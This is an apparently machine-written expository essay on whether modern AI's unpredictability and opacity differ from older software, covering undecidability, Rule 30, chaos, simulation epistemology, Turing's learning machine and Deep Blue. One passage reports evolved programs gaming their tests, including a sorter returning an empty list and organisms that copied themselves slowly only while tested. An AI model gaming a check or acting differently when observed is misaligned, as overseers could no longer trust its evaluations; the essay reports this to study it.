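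Other assumptions turned out to be wrong in December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They wrote that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed", but did not say which systems are affected. The NSA had already advised operators of national-security systems to replace older methods faster. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred from the wording of that advice that 256-bit elliptic curves, which secure a large share of web connections, are probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Bellovin, relying on Valsorda's analysis, reached the same conclusion and added that the NSA's continued acceptance of RSA encryption suggests that AI has made no progress on factoring.

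There is no public sign that these findings affect hash functions. The advisory's examples of algorithms to look out for, which Valsorda quotes, do not include one, but this is weak evidence because the examples concern key exchange, signatures and certificates, where a hash function would not necessarily be listed separately. Anthropic and OpenAI provided stronger evidence when they wrote that their findings do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. One of those standards, a signature scheme called SLH-DSA, relies entirely on hash functions and can use SHA-256, so a serious weakness in SHA-256 would probably have affected it. Separately, NIST (2026) assessed Anthropic's published results, which concern lattice-based methods rather than hash-based ones, and remained confident in its standards.

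### The halting problem

Someone may yet find a shortcut for a problem that looks infeasible, but for an undecidable problem, a proof rules out any method that works in every case. The best-known example is the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop or run for ever. An argument Alan Turing published in 1936 implies that no program can solve every case.

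Suppose a program H could take the text of any program P and an input x, and always finish and correctly return whether P "stops" or "runs for ever" on x. A programmer could then write a program D that takes the text of P and uses H to find out what P would do with its own text as input. D loops for ever if H returns "stops", and stops if H returns "runs for ever". When D runs on its own text, it therefore does the opposite of whatever H returns about it. H is wrong in either case, so no such program can exist.

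People can still settle particular cases. In 2002 Jeffrey Lagarias proved that the Riemann hypothesis is true exactly when every whole number n from 1 upwards satisfies

σ(n) ≤ Hₙ + exp(Hₙ) ln(Hₙ),

where σ(n) is the sum of the numbers that divide n, and Hₙ is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n as before. For n = 12 the left side is 28 and the right side about 28.3. A few lines of code could check one n after another and stop at the first failure. For decades nobody knew whether that program would ever stop, although everyone could follow each step. The proof that Levent Alpöge released in November 2026 shows that it never will. What Turing's result excludes is one method that works for every program.

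In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice published a much broader result, now known as Rice's theorem. A property of programs is non-trivial if it concerns only what a program returns for its inputs, and if some programs have it and others do not. For any such property, no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has it. Sorting lists correctly is one example. Given any program P and input x, we can write a program Q that runs P on x, ignores the result, and then sorts its input list. Q sorts correctly if P stops on x, and otherwise never returns. A perfect checker for sorting programs would therefore solve the halting problem.

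Quicksort is nevertheless correct, and its designer can prove it. Programmers deal with Rice's theorem by writing programs whose properties they can establish, and by rejecting or rewriting programs they can't follow.

In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues applied the same reasoning to AI. They considered a program that runs P on x and then harms people, and argued that no program can decide in every case whether a superintelligent program would cause harm. Their conclusion holds, but it applies equally to whether a payroll program would print the wrong total, because the proof doesn't depend on the program being intelligent or produced by training.

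### Programs without shortcuts

The physicist Stephen Wolfram has argued since the 1980s that many simple processes are computationally irreducible, meaning that predicting what they will do takes nearly as much work as running them. The toy generator is reducible because its numbers repeat every sixteen steps. A million is a multiple of sixteen, so the millionth number must be 7, the seed.

Wolfram's favourite candidate for an irreducible process is Rule 30, which produces rows of black and white cells. Each new cell depends on three cells in the row above: the one directly over it and that cell's two neighbours. The new cell is black if the left one is black or at least one of the other two is, but not both. With 1 for black and 0 for white, a single black cell leads to these rows:

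1

111

11001

1101111

110010001

The left edge soon becomes regular, but the middle column begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and looks random. Wolfram's Mathematica software has used the column as a source of random numbers. He argued for irreducibility largely on the grounds that searches for a shortcut had failed, which is the same sort of evidence that cryptographers have for SHA-256. In 2019 he offered a prize for settling whether computing the nth cell of the column always takes at least about n steps.

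If a large language model were irreducible, its developers could learn a reply only by producing it. Anyone running Rule 30 is in the same position, so irreducibility doesn't separate AI from older software either. Language models seem to be less irreducible than hash functions. To save time, operators often have a small model draft the next few tokens and the large model check them all at once, which works because the two frequently agree. By contrast, no known program that takes less computation than SHA-256 can predict even one bit of the hash noticeably better than chance.

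### Checking a network on every input

Undecidability is in some ways less of a problem for a neural network than for an ordinary program. The programs in the proofs above can loop forever and accept inputs of any length. A typical network does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each token, and operators limit the length of requests and replies, so it always stops. If the weights are fixed, the set of inputs is finite and the network makes no random draws, someone could in principle check its output for every input. The halting problem returns when a model can write and run programs, but the difficulty then lies in those programs.

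Checking every possible input is practical for a very small network. If the network has 20 yes-or-no inputs, there are 1,048,576 cases, which a laptop can check in seconds. If it reads a picture of 28 by 28 black or white dots, there are 2⁷⁸⁴ cases, or about 10²³⁶. A language model can be given any of the 9.5 × 10⁹³ sequences of 20 tokens that Hydari and Iqbal counted, and a machine that checked a billion billion of them every second would need about 3 × 10⁶⁸ years. Exhaustive checking therefore can't feasibly answer questions about all of a large network's replies, just as trying inputs can't feasibly find a SHA-256 collision.

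The strict form of the halting problem doesn't apply to real computers either, since their memory is limited. A program with 1,000 bits of memory has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states. If it takes no new input and is still running after that many steps, it must have returned to an earlier state and will repeat itself for ever. Waiting that long is impossible, so in practice the theorems still indicate which general methods are not worth looking for.

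An exhaustive check also needs a way to recognise a wrong output. For sorting, a few lines of code can do this. Checking whether a language model's replies are true or polite would require a judgement on each one, which unlimited computing power would not supply.

### How long a complete explanation must be

*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, a paper from May 2026, proves that no model that performs well in a sufficiently complicated environment can have an explanation that is both short and completely faithful. An explanation is completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate the probability of every possible output to any desired precision. The model's own code and weights would qualify, but they are far too long for a person to read.

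The theorem measures complication by Kolmogorov complexity. For an answer y to a question x, this is the length of the shortest program that prints y when given x, written C(y|x). Let Q(y|x) be the probability that the model gives that answer, and let |e| be the length of the explanation in bits. Leaving out a constant and a small logarithmic term, the result is

−log₂ Q(y|x) + |e| ≥ C(y|x).

An explanation of a model can help compress the right answer to a question. Someone who has the explanation can work out the model's probabilities and use a code that gives likely answers short descriptions. The answer y to a question x then takes about −log₂ Q(y|x) bits, where Q(y|x) is the probability the model gives it. Together, the explanation and the coded answer form a program that prints y, so they must be at least as long as the shortest such program, whose length is the complexity of y. Suppose,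 with invented numbers, that the right answer is a detailed picture with a complexity of 1,000,000 bits and that the model gives it a probability of 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. The coded picture takes about 200,000 bits, so the explanation must have at least about 800,000 bits, or about 114,000 characters of plain English text.

The theorem's force depends on why the answers are complicated. If a request has an enormous number of equally good replies, even an excellent model gives each of them a tiny probability. The first term can then be almost as large as C(y|x), so the inequality can hold with hardly any explanation. The paper points out that this is not so in general, but the theorem has force only where a model gives the right answer a fairly high probability and a short program could not have found it. The paper hypothesizes that language meets both conditions, because computers wrote poor text until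 models became very large. It leaves partial explanations for future work and recommends that researchers pursue them.

The result also isn't specific to AI. The paper defines an AI broadly enough to include any computable relation between inputs and outputs, even programs that nobody trained, such as one that returns the encyclopedia article for a given title. A complete account of what that program returns for "whale" must be about as long as the compressed article, which is unsurprising. The theorem also sets no limit on running time, so it doesn't show whether an output is quick or slow to compute. SHA-256 can be completely explained in a few pages, but the explanation gives almost no help in working backwards from a hash value to an input.

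## Large programs and simulations that nobody can follow step by step

By the 1960s, computer scientists were describing programs that had outgrown their makers' understanding without anyone intending it. The designers of SHA-256 scrambled its output on purpose, and programmers choose to use random pivots, so a critic of the continuity argument could say that such programs surprise people only because somebody built the surprise in. That objection is harder to make about the programs described in the 1960s.

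Programmers can lose track of how a program works by improving it. *Why Programming Is a Good Medium for Expressing Poorly Understood and Sloppily-Formulated Ideas* (Minsky, 1967) gives the example of a program for the puzzle in which missionaries and cannibals must cross a river in a small boat. In the first version, the missionaries got eaten. The programmer, Warren Teitelman, then typed in a piece of "advice" that made the part measuring progress reject dangerous moves, which he could do without knowing how that part worked. But an earlier piece of advice might stop the new check from running in some situations, and someone would still get eaten. The programmer would then have to study the whole program or add another patch and see what happened.

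Minsky thought that after enough patches a programmer "begins to hope instead of know". If several people patch the same program, none of them understands all of it. He used this to argue against the saying that a computer does only what its programmer told it to do, since by then "There isn't any one programmer."

Joseph Weizenbaum, Minsky's colleague at MIT, found the same thing alarming. *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (Weizenbaum, 1972) contrasted Mathlab, a program for applied mathematics, with many government and military programs. Mathlab was based on explicit theory, so a user who rejected one of its results had either found a programming error or disagreed with the mathematics. The government and military programs were patchworks of techniques that teams had put together over years. By the time such a system came into use, most of its programmers had left, and no small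 group could understand it. People then relied on rules that nobody knew explicitly, and they couldn't change the rules much without breaking the system.

Weizenbaum cited the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who had warned in 1960 that people might not understand a machine's workings until long after it had finished its task. Weizenbaum's 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, has a chapter called "Incomprehensible Programs". The magazine *Computers and People* (1976), which reprinted the book's introduction, also quoted a remark close to Minsky's: "There are many ways to 'tell' a computer something."

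Some of Weizenbaum's examples were Pentagon systems that few readers could have examined, so his article is better evidence of what experts believed than of how incomprehensible the systems were. His student Rosenberg (1980) made the claim more precise in *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, arguing that incomprehensibility depends on who is using a system and for what, not only on the system itself. An airline's booking system can be clear to the clerk who uses it every day but baffling to the analyst who has to modify it.

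### Bugs that need several causes

Large programs also surprise their makers through bugs, some of which appear only when code, data and hardware combine in a particular way. The Therac-25, a machine for treating cancer with radiation, gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. One of its bugs arose only if an operator selected X-rays by mistake and changed the selection to an electron beam within about eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets. The screen showed the correction, but part of the program kept using the old setting. Operators became fast enough to trigger the bug only with practice. The older Therac-20 had the same bug, but nobody noticed because separate safety circuits prevented an overdose.

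In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch because its guidance software tried to store a number related to its sideways speed as a 16-bit signed integer, which has a maximum of 32,767. The software came from Ariane 4 and had worked on every flight of that rocket, none of which had produced such a large value.

Nobody can test every path through a large program, since a program with only 100 independent yes-or-no decisions has 2¹⁰⁰ possible paths. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018), a paper on computer simulations, cites the philosophers John Symons and Jack Horner, who accept this limit but still think people can trust a large program's results.

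These failures support the first premise of the continuity argument, since the designers did not know what their programs would do. But investigators later traced each failure to particular instructions, which a programmer could then rewrite. Bugs of this kind are hard to predict but fairly easy to understand once someone has found them.

### Chaos

The weather-forecasting package that titotal mentioned in the 2024 thread is unpredictable for another reason. A weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes. It uses the temperature, pressure, humidity and wind in each box to calculate their values a few minutes later, then repeats the calculation thousands of times.

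In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a simple weather model from the middle of an earlier run. He typed in 0.506 from a printout, although the computer had been using 0.506127. The difference between the two runs doubled about every four simulated days, and during the second month they stopped resembling each other at all. Scientists call this sensitivity to small differences chaos.

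A rule with one line shows the same behaviour. Take a number x between 0 and 1, replace it with 4x(1 − x), and repeat. Here are the results from two starting values that differ by 0.0001:

| Step | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3000 | 0.3001 |
| 2 | 0.5376 | 0.5372 |
| 4 | 0.0225 | 0.0220 |
| 6 | 0.3208 | 0.3143 |
| 8 | 0.4476 | 0.4755 |
| 10 | 0.0434 | 0.0096 |
| 12 | 0.5542 | 0.1465 |

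While the gap is small, it doubles at each step on average. Measuring the starting value a thousand times more accurately therefore gives only about ten more useful steps.

Rounding causes the same trouble. In algebra, 4x(1 − x) equals 4x − 4x², but a computer rounds them differently at around the sixteenth digit. Two programmers who picked different versions would get unrelated numbers after fifty or sixty steps, even though neither had made a mistake. The replies about Richard Feynman at temperature zero diverged in a similar way, when tiny rounding differences changed one token and the rest of the text followed from it.

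The long-run behaviour of the rule is easy to predict. For nearly every starting value, the numbers average 0.5, and the share of them below any value x is

(2/π) arcsin(√x).

About 20% of the numbers are therefore above 0.9, whether the run began at 0.3 or 0.3001. Ulam and von Neumann, the inventors of the Monte Carlo method, suggested this rule as a source of random-looking numbers in 1947. If we change the 4 to 3.2, almost any starting number leads to a sequence that eventually alternates between about 0.513 and 0.799. So we can say how changing the rule affects the pattern, even when we can't predict the fortieth number.

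Forecasters can predict little about the weather on a particular day more than about two weeks ahead, and they run their models dozens of times from slightly different starting states to see how far the results spread. But climate scientists use similar models to estimate averages over decades, which depend much more on factors like sunlight and carbon dioxide than on today's wind.

Titotal's weather package is a good example of a program whose output is hard to predict, because nobody can state its forecast without running it. But much of the unpredictability people attribute to the package comes from the weather. Running it again on the same machine with the same starting numbers gives the same forecast. Forecasts go wrong because those numbers, or the model's physics, don't quite match the real atmosphere. The developers also know which equations the program should solve, and they can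 check its forecast against the next day's measurements.

### The quarrel over simulation

Philosophers of science also argued about whether computers had brought them anything new. Paul Humphreys thought they had, mainly because of what he called epistemic opacity ("epistemic" means relating to knowledge). By his definition, a process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all.

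Durán and Formanek treat the relevant elements as the steps of an argument for believing the result. To know them, a person must have access to every step and be able to check them all in the time available. Someone who understands a processor's circuits can do this for a program that prints "hello world". The largest supercomputers carry out about a billion billion operations a second, and a person checking one operation a second would need about 32 billion years to check one second of that work.

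According to *Computer simulations in science and engineering* (Durán, 2019), Humphreys concluded from this that although people had always been the final judges of scientific knowledge, there were now "superior, non-human, epistemic authorities". Humphreys listed four new topics for philosophers: opacity, how a simulation unfolds in time, how its symbols get their meaning, and the difference between what people can know in principle and in practice.

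Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss argued in 2009 that simulation, though very important to science, raised mostly variants of old philosophical problems about models and experiments. They thought philosophers had wrongly inferred that a new scientific method must bring new philosophical problems, and that any truly new problems were mostly mathematical or psychological. Durán also doubts that simulation forces anyone to rewrite the philosophy of science, but he still counts it as philosophically novel if it gives old problems a new meaning.

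This closely resembles the dispute about AI. Humphreys argued that a method people could not check for themselves raised a new kind of problem, and his critics replied that the problem was old. His focus on opacity arguably made his case stronger, since many people who worry about AI care more about being unable to check an answer than about being unable to predict it. But if the number of steps makes a process opaque, weather models were opaque decades before language models existed. Anyone who thinks AI is different needs to find a kind of opacity that weather models lack. Humphreys later looked for one in neural networks. He held that the computer constructs the internal representations, as Ratti (2026) recounts in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*.

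Julian Newman argued that scientists who could not understand their simulations had failed to use good engineering practices. In a passage that Durán and Formanek quote, he wrote that "well architected software is not epistemically opaque", because its separate modules help people find and correct errors.

Newman has a point about the patchworks that Minsky and Weizenbaum described. A program can be far too long to take in at a glance and still be reliable. In 2009 a team in Australia completed a proof that seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code, behaves as its specification requires. Durán and Formanek reply that good engineering creates opacity of its own by deliberately hiding details. A programmer who uses somebody else's sorting module usually doesn't know how it works, let alone what the processor does when it runs. Tidy code also doesn't reduce the number of steps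 a computer carries out, and a perfectly written version of the rule 4x(1 − x) would be just as chaotic.

### Trusting a program without following it

People may have good reasons to believe a program's result even if nobody can check the steps. Before the debate over simulation began, the philosopher James Moor argued in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979) that a good enough track record is sufficient evidence of a computer's competence, even for someone who knows nothing about its internal workings. We judge other people's competence in much the same way.

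Moor added that this works best where the standards are clear. If someone regularly picks winning horses, it hardly matters whether they can explain how. When standards are fuzzy, as in grading students' work, it is hard to say how many decisions were correct, and reasons become more important. His example of a program working under fuzzy standards was MYCIN, which used more than 200 rules to recommend drugs for bacterial infections and could display its reasons. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found 75% of its recommendations acceptable.

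Durán and Formanek developed a similar idea into what they call computational reliabilism. On this view, a researcher is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is a reliable process, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. They borrow an example from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, in which a good cup of espresso from a reliable machine makes it more likely that the next cup will be good, while a lucky cup from a bad machine does not.

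Durán and Formanek give four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable. The strongest is verification and validation. For a weather model, verification means checking that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation means comparing its forecasts with the real weather. The second is checking whether quite different models agree. One team compared two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one that represented individual people and one that tracked whole populations on a grid. The third is a history of successes and failures, and the fourth is expert knowledge, which Durán and Formanek consider rather weak on its own because experts can be idiosyncratic.

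Each source must also be reliable. If a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated takes its random starting positions from a faulty generator, nobody should trust the outcome. Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain of checks ends.

A program's good record is also evidence only about conditions like those in which it ran. Ariane 4's guidance software had an excellent record, but that record was a poor guide to how the software would behave on the faster Ariane 5. Developers of language models have the same difficulty whenever users ask for something the tests did not cover, and many requests also lack Moor's clear standards.

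### Simulation and machine learning in black-hole imaging

Astronomers who study black holes use both opaque simulations and machine learning, so their work allows a direct comparison. In *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, Doboszewski and Elder (2026) found the opacity of the simulations more troubling than that of the machine learning.

The Event Horizon Telescope, a network of radio telescopes around the world, has produced images of two black holes. To interpret the images, its scientists simulate hot gas moving in strong gravity. For Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, they tested many simulated versions against eleven facts drawn from observation. None of their standard models matched all eleven. Two matched nine, but failed to match how much the source varies over time. Six less conventional models passed every test at first, but each failed at least one when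 the scientists ran it for longer.

The scientists could not tell what caused the mismatch. The models might have left out some physics, one of the observations might have been wrong, or the numerical methods might have been at fault. Doboszewski and Elder call these models, which used no machine learning, opaque for this reason. The other black hole, M87*, did not pose this problem, because a clear class of models reproduces its properties.

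They contrast this with a search for asteroid trails in Hubble Space Telescope images. After 11,482 volunteers marked 1,488 trails, the researchers used these results to train a neural network. The network then picked out 2,487 more possible trails, and the researchers examined these and confirmed 1,701. Nobody needed to know how the network recognised a trail. About a third of its candidates were wrong or at least unconfirmed, so the researchers seem to have trusted their own check and used the network to shorten the search.

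Doboszewski and Elder accept opaque machine learning where other methods provide independent checks. They are more worried about PRIMO, a machine-learning method that produced a sharper image of the black hole M87*, even though its calculations are easier to follow than a deep network's. PRIMO learned from simulations of gas around black holes, so it could reproduce their errors.

This supports the view that modern AI's opacity does not differ in kind from that of earlier software. The scientists who built the Sagittarius A* simulations wrote the equations themselves and still could not find what was wrong, while the asteroid researchers' network caused no trouble even though nobody could follow it. But the simulation scientists knew what each equation was supposed to represent, so they had a list of possible causes. The asteroid researchers had no such list for their network's weights and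 got by without one because a person can recognise a trail in a picture.

### Designs that nobody drew up

People wrote every program in the debate over simulation, even those that no one fully understood. Evolutionary algorithms, which researchers have used since the 1960s, can produce a final design that people don't have to write themselves. The computer starts with random candidates, scores them, makes altered copies of the best ones, and then repeats the scoring and copying.

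In 1996 Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, used this method on a real chip whose circuits a computer could rewire. He wanted a circuit that could tell a tone of 1,000 cycles a second from one of 10,000. He used 100 of the chip's cells, each with 18 bits of settings, for a total of 1,800 bits per circuit. The computer began with 50 random circuits. It loaded each one onto the chip, fed it both tones, and scored it higher the more its average output voltage differed between them. It then made the next 50 by combining the settings of high-scoring circuits and flipping a few bits at random. After about 3,500 generations, the best circuit distinguished the tones almost perfectly.

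The chip's cells react in billionths of a second, while even the faster tone takes a ten-thousandth of a second per cycle, so an engineer would normally have used a clock to time the tones. Thompson had not supplied one. He fixed the cells' outputs to find out which cells mattered, and fewer than half did. Some of those had no wired path to the output, so they must have affected the rest through some other physical property. The same settings worked less well on a different part of the same chip. The complete list of 1,800 bits would therefore still have left out part of the explanation.

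Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and many colleagues collected similar stories in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2020). In one, researchers used an evolutionary program to repair a faulty sorting program. Their test checked whether the output numbers were in order, and the evolved version always returned an empty list, in which nothing is out of order. In another, the computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to stop simulated organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant separately and removed any that copied itself faster than its parent. The population soon filled with organisms that copied themselves quickly outside the test but not during it, because the inputs differed.

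The sorting researchers knew exactly what they wanted, but their test measured something slightly different. Quicksort's designer could have written the same flawed test, but would be very unlikely to have written a program that returned nothing. A search keeps whatever scores well, even a program like that.

Manheim's point that an algorithm "grows" the numbers in an AI model also applies to Thompson's circuit. Thompson chose a chip, two tones and a way of scoring, but no human chose the circuit's 1,800 bits. So this supposedly new feature of AI is at least thirty years old, on a small scale. A language model with 100 billion weights of 16 bits each has nearly a billion times as many bits as Thompson's circuit. It is also much harder to check, because nobody can try it on every request a user might make, whereas Thompson could test his circuit on both of the tones it had to recognise.

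## Surprise, from Turing's programs to chess engines

Adrian Thompson's circuit worked in a way he did not expect, and an evolved sorting program surprised its researchers by producing an empty list. People argued about what a machine could add to its maker's instructions long before anyone had a working computer. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage planned but never completed. She wrote that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

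Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, treated this remark as one of nine objections to the idea that machines could think. He accepted that Lovelace had seen no evidence of a machine that could think for itself, but pointed out that the Analytical Engine, with enough storage and speed, could have imitated any other digital computer, including one that learns. In a footnote he observed that Lovelace's sentence does not contain the word "only". Other people added that word later, producing the saying that Minsky attacked in 1967.

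Turing then took up a variant of the objection, that a machine can never take us by surprise. He replied that machines surprised him very often, mostly because he hadn't properly worked out what to expect. He might assume that the voltage at two points in a circuit was the same, forget the assumption, and be astonished by the result of his experiment. He thought that people who believe machines can't surprise us make a mistake common among philosophers and mathematicians, which is to assume that a mind that has a fact immediately has all its consequences too. Knowing a rule doesn't mean knowing its results, which is also why the designers of a hash function can't state its next value.

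### Turing's number program and his learning machine

Another of the nine objections was that people cannot be machines because no set of rules tells a person what to do in every situation, such as when a traffic light shows red and green at once. Turing agreed about rules of that sort, but he thought human behaviour might still follow undiscovered natural laws. He argued that patient observation might not reveal such laws even if they existed, because it can fail to reveal the rules of even a small computer program.

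Turing had set up a program on the computer at Manchester that used 1,000 units of storage. Given a sixteen-figure number, it returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its outputs to predict the output for a number they had not tried.

Trying all 10¹⁶ numbers, including those that begin with zeros, would take about 630 million years at two seconds each. In the thousand years that Turing suggested as a reasonable time for the observer to succeed, the observer could try about 16 billion, or one in every 630,000. Turing offered a challenge but no proof, so the evidence that the program has no detectable pattern is weaker than the evidence for SHA-256, which thousands of people have attacked. The observer also couldn't be sure that the program was free of chance because, as Turing noted elsewhere in the paper, a machine that bases its choices on the digits of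 π can look just like one that throws dice.

Turing's learning machine was mostly a plan. He guessed that a computer would need about a billion binary digits of storage to pass for a human in written conversation. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working at his speed would need fifty years. He thought it would be quicker to write a program resembling a child's mind, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and then educate it.

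The teacher would educate the machine partly through rewards, which would make whatever it had just done more likely, and punishments, which would make it less likely. If the machine learned badly, the experimenter would change the child program and try again, which Turing compared to mutation and natural selection. He saw that teaching by rewards and punishments alone would be slow, because they can convey no more information than the number of signals the teacher sends, so he wanted the teacher to be able to give orders in some language too. He built one simple child machine and taught it a few things, but admitted that his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

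Turing expected the teacher of a learning machine to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent. He thought this would be especially true late in the education of a machine that began as a well-tested child program. In ordinary computing, he wrote, the programmer aims to have a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment, and achieves this only with a struggle. At the start of the paper, he had wanted "machine" to include devices that work but whose builders can't satisfactorily describe how, because they used largely experimental methods.

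| Machine | Person | Knowledge of the inner workings | Ability to predict behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manchester program | Someone who sees only the replies | None | None for untried numbers, if Turing was right |
| Manchester program | Turing, who wrote it | Complete | Any reply, by working through the steps |
| Learning machine | Its teacher | Very little | Partial |

The Manchester program is unpredictable only to people who lack its instructions, since anyone with the instructions and a second computer could predict every reply. A printout of the learning machine's storage would help its teacher much less, because nobody wrote most of the contents and the teacher might not understand them. Yet the teacher can predict some of the machine's behaviour without a printout, much as a schoolteacher can often tell which pupils will finish their homework without knowing how their brains work.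 So opacity and failure to predict a program's output can occur separately.

Both sides in the dispute about modern AI can therefore quote Turing. When he wrote that machines surprised him all the time, he was describing the ordinary computers of the 1940s, which supports the first premise of the continuity argument. But he also thought a learning machine would differ clearly from those computers in how much its teacher understands about it. This was a forecast, since the machine he had tried to teach had learned hardly anything.

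### Trivial surprises

The legal philosopher Sylvie Delacroix objects that Turing answered a claim Lovelace never made. Lovelace wrote nothing about surprise in her notes. A rainbow can surprise people without originating anything, and a friend who proves an original theorem may surprise nobody who knows how good she is. Delacroix considers Turing's surprises trivial because they arise when somebody fails to finish a calculation. She contrasts them with surprises that make people reconsider what they thought they understood.

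One of Delacroix's examples is "move 37", which DeepMind's program AlphaGo played in a game of Go in 2016. It was a legal move that no expert had thought worth making, and it forced experts to revise their ideas about strategy. Delacroix still thinks it was the experts who originated something, because they recognised what the move implied. In her view, originating something means challenging shared expectations while remaining intelligible to the people who hold them, and she argues that machines lack the powers of interpretation this requires. Turing did hold the view she criticises. In a 1951 BBC broadcast, he said he would be inclined to credit a machine with originating something if its program led it to do something interesting that nobody had anticipated.

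Delacroix seems right about what Lovelace meant, but this does little to weaken the continuity argument. The argument doesn't require a program to originate anything, and even a trivial surprise is enough for its first premise.

Mathematicians have two measures of surprise that separate cases in a similar way. The surprisal of an event with probability p is −log₂ p bits, so it depends only on how unlikely the event seemed. Bayesian surprise depends on how much the event changes someone's mind. If a person gave explanation i the probability pᵢ before the event and qᵢ afterwards, the Bayesian surprise is the sum, over all the explanations, of

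qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/pᵢ).

The SHA-256 value of a new input has a surprisal of 256 bits for someone who hasn't computed it. But seeing the value changes nobody's beliefs about how SHA-256 works, so the Bayesian surprise is about zero. A move on Go's 361-point board has a surprisal of only about 8.5 bits, even to someone who thought every point equally likely, but move 37 changed what experts believed about the game. Delacroix accepts such measures as engineering tools but thinks they miss the surprises that come from an effort to be original.

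### How Deep Blue chose its moves

Turing described learning as a search for behaviour that will satisfy the teacher, and he suggested including some randomness in the search. His example was finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. Trying the numbers in order from 51 finds the answer, 81, on the 31st attempt, while random guessing takes 149 attempts on average. Turing's advice applies to problems with many solutions. He expected learning to be such a problem, but his example has only one solution.

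Chess programs also use search. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, looked for moves that would lead to a win. Suppose such a program can play move A or move B. After A, the opponent has two replies, which lead to positions worth +3 and −5 to the program. After B, the replies lead to positions worth +1 and 0. A good opponent will choose the reply that is worse for the program, so A is worth −5 and B is worth 0. The program plays B, even though A could have led to the best position. If it examines B first, it can stop examining A as soon as it finds the reply worth −5, because A is already worse than B.

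Deep Blue searched many moves ahead and scored the final positions with a formula its programmers had written, which considered factors such as the pieces on the board and the safety of each king. A typical position allows about 35 moves, so six moves by each player lead to about 3.4 × 10¹⁸ positions. Deep Blue could examine about 200 million positions a second, so it would have needed more than 500 years to choose a move by examining them all. Dropping hopeless branches early can reduce the number to about 3.7 billion at best, which Deep Blue could examine in less than 20 seconds.

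In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky use Deep Blue to answer the claim that machines can only do exactly what people tell them. If that were true, Deep Blue's programmers would have had to store a move for every position it could meet, and there are far too many. The stored moves would also have been no better than the programmers' own judgement, and none of the programmers could have beaten Kasparov. To build a program that could, they had to give up predicting its moves, though they could still be confident that its moves would tend to steer the game towards a win.

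Deep Blue's programmers could predict many of its opening moves, since it played them from a library that people had prepared. But in an unfamiliar position with no forced reply, they often had little idea what it would do.

### Why random moves are different

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in Intelligence*, compares this to being driven to the airport by a friend in a strange city. The passenger can't predict whether the friend will turn left or right at the next junction, but is confident that they will reach the airport. The passenger only needs to know that the friend wants to get there and drives well enough to do it, and can be confident without a map or even knowing where the journey started.

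*Vingean uncertainty*, an article from Arbital, a former website that explained ideas about AI and mathematics, uses an imaginary program called RandomBlue to show how a chess engine's unpredictability differs from chance. A spectator watches Deep Blue play and estimates the probability of each legal move at every turn. RandomBlue picks its moves at random with those probabilities. The spectator is equally uncertain about either program's next move, but expects Deep Blue to win and has no reason to expect that of RandomBlue.

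Suppose the spectator is a beginner who sees 20 legal moves at each turn and gives each a 5% chance, and that one of the 20 is always disastrous. Over 40 turns, RandomBlue has only a 13% chance of avoiding every disaster. Deep Blue will avoid nearly all of them because it checks what each move leads to. The beginner's probabilities don't reflect this, since they describe the moves one at a time.

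If RandomBlue makes an unexpected move that looks terrible, the move probably is terrible and the spectator should expect RandomBlue to lose quickly, whereas if Deep Blue makes the same move, the spectator has probably overlooked something.

That inference sometimes fails. According to Nautilus' *Why the Chess Computer Deep Blue Played Like a Human* (2014), Kasparov came to believe that the machine had something like human intuition, because it had turned down a decisive short-term advantage as though it sensed danger. A program that searches deeply enough can do this without intuition. The writer Nate Silver reported in 2012 that one of Deep Blue's builders had told him an odd move in the first game came from a bug, which made the program choose a legal move at random. Kasparov had apparently taken the move as a sign of superior calculation.

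Some readers of Yudkowsky's essay doubted that there was anything special about predicting an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. One commenter pointed out that nobody can calculate a ball's path through a pinball machine, yet everybody knows it will end up in the hole at the bottom. Another answered that the odds of each bounce are enough to prove that the ball will reach the bottom, but a spectator can't predict that Kasparov will win from the odds they give to each of his moves without also knowing what he is trying to do.

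A harder case, also from the comments, is a thermostat set to 20°C. Nobody can say when it will turn the heating on next Tuesday, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room, but the temperature is easy to predict. The commenter regarded this as a plain fact about control systems. The thermostat's switching is hard to predict because of what happens around it, whereas Deep Blue's moves are hard to predict even for someone who can see the whole board. Still, the example shows that people relied on devices with unpredictable actions and predictable results well before they had computers.

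### Vingean uncertainty

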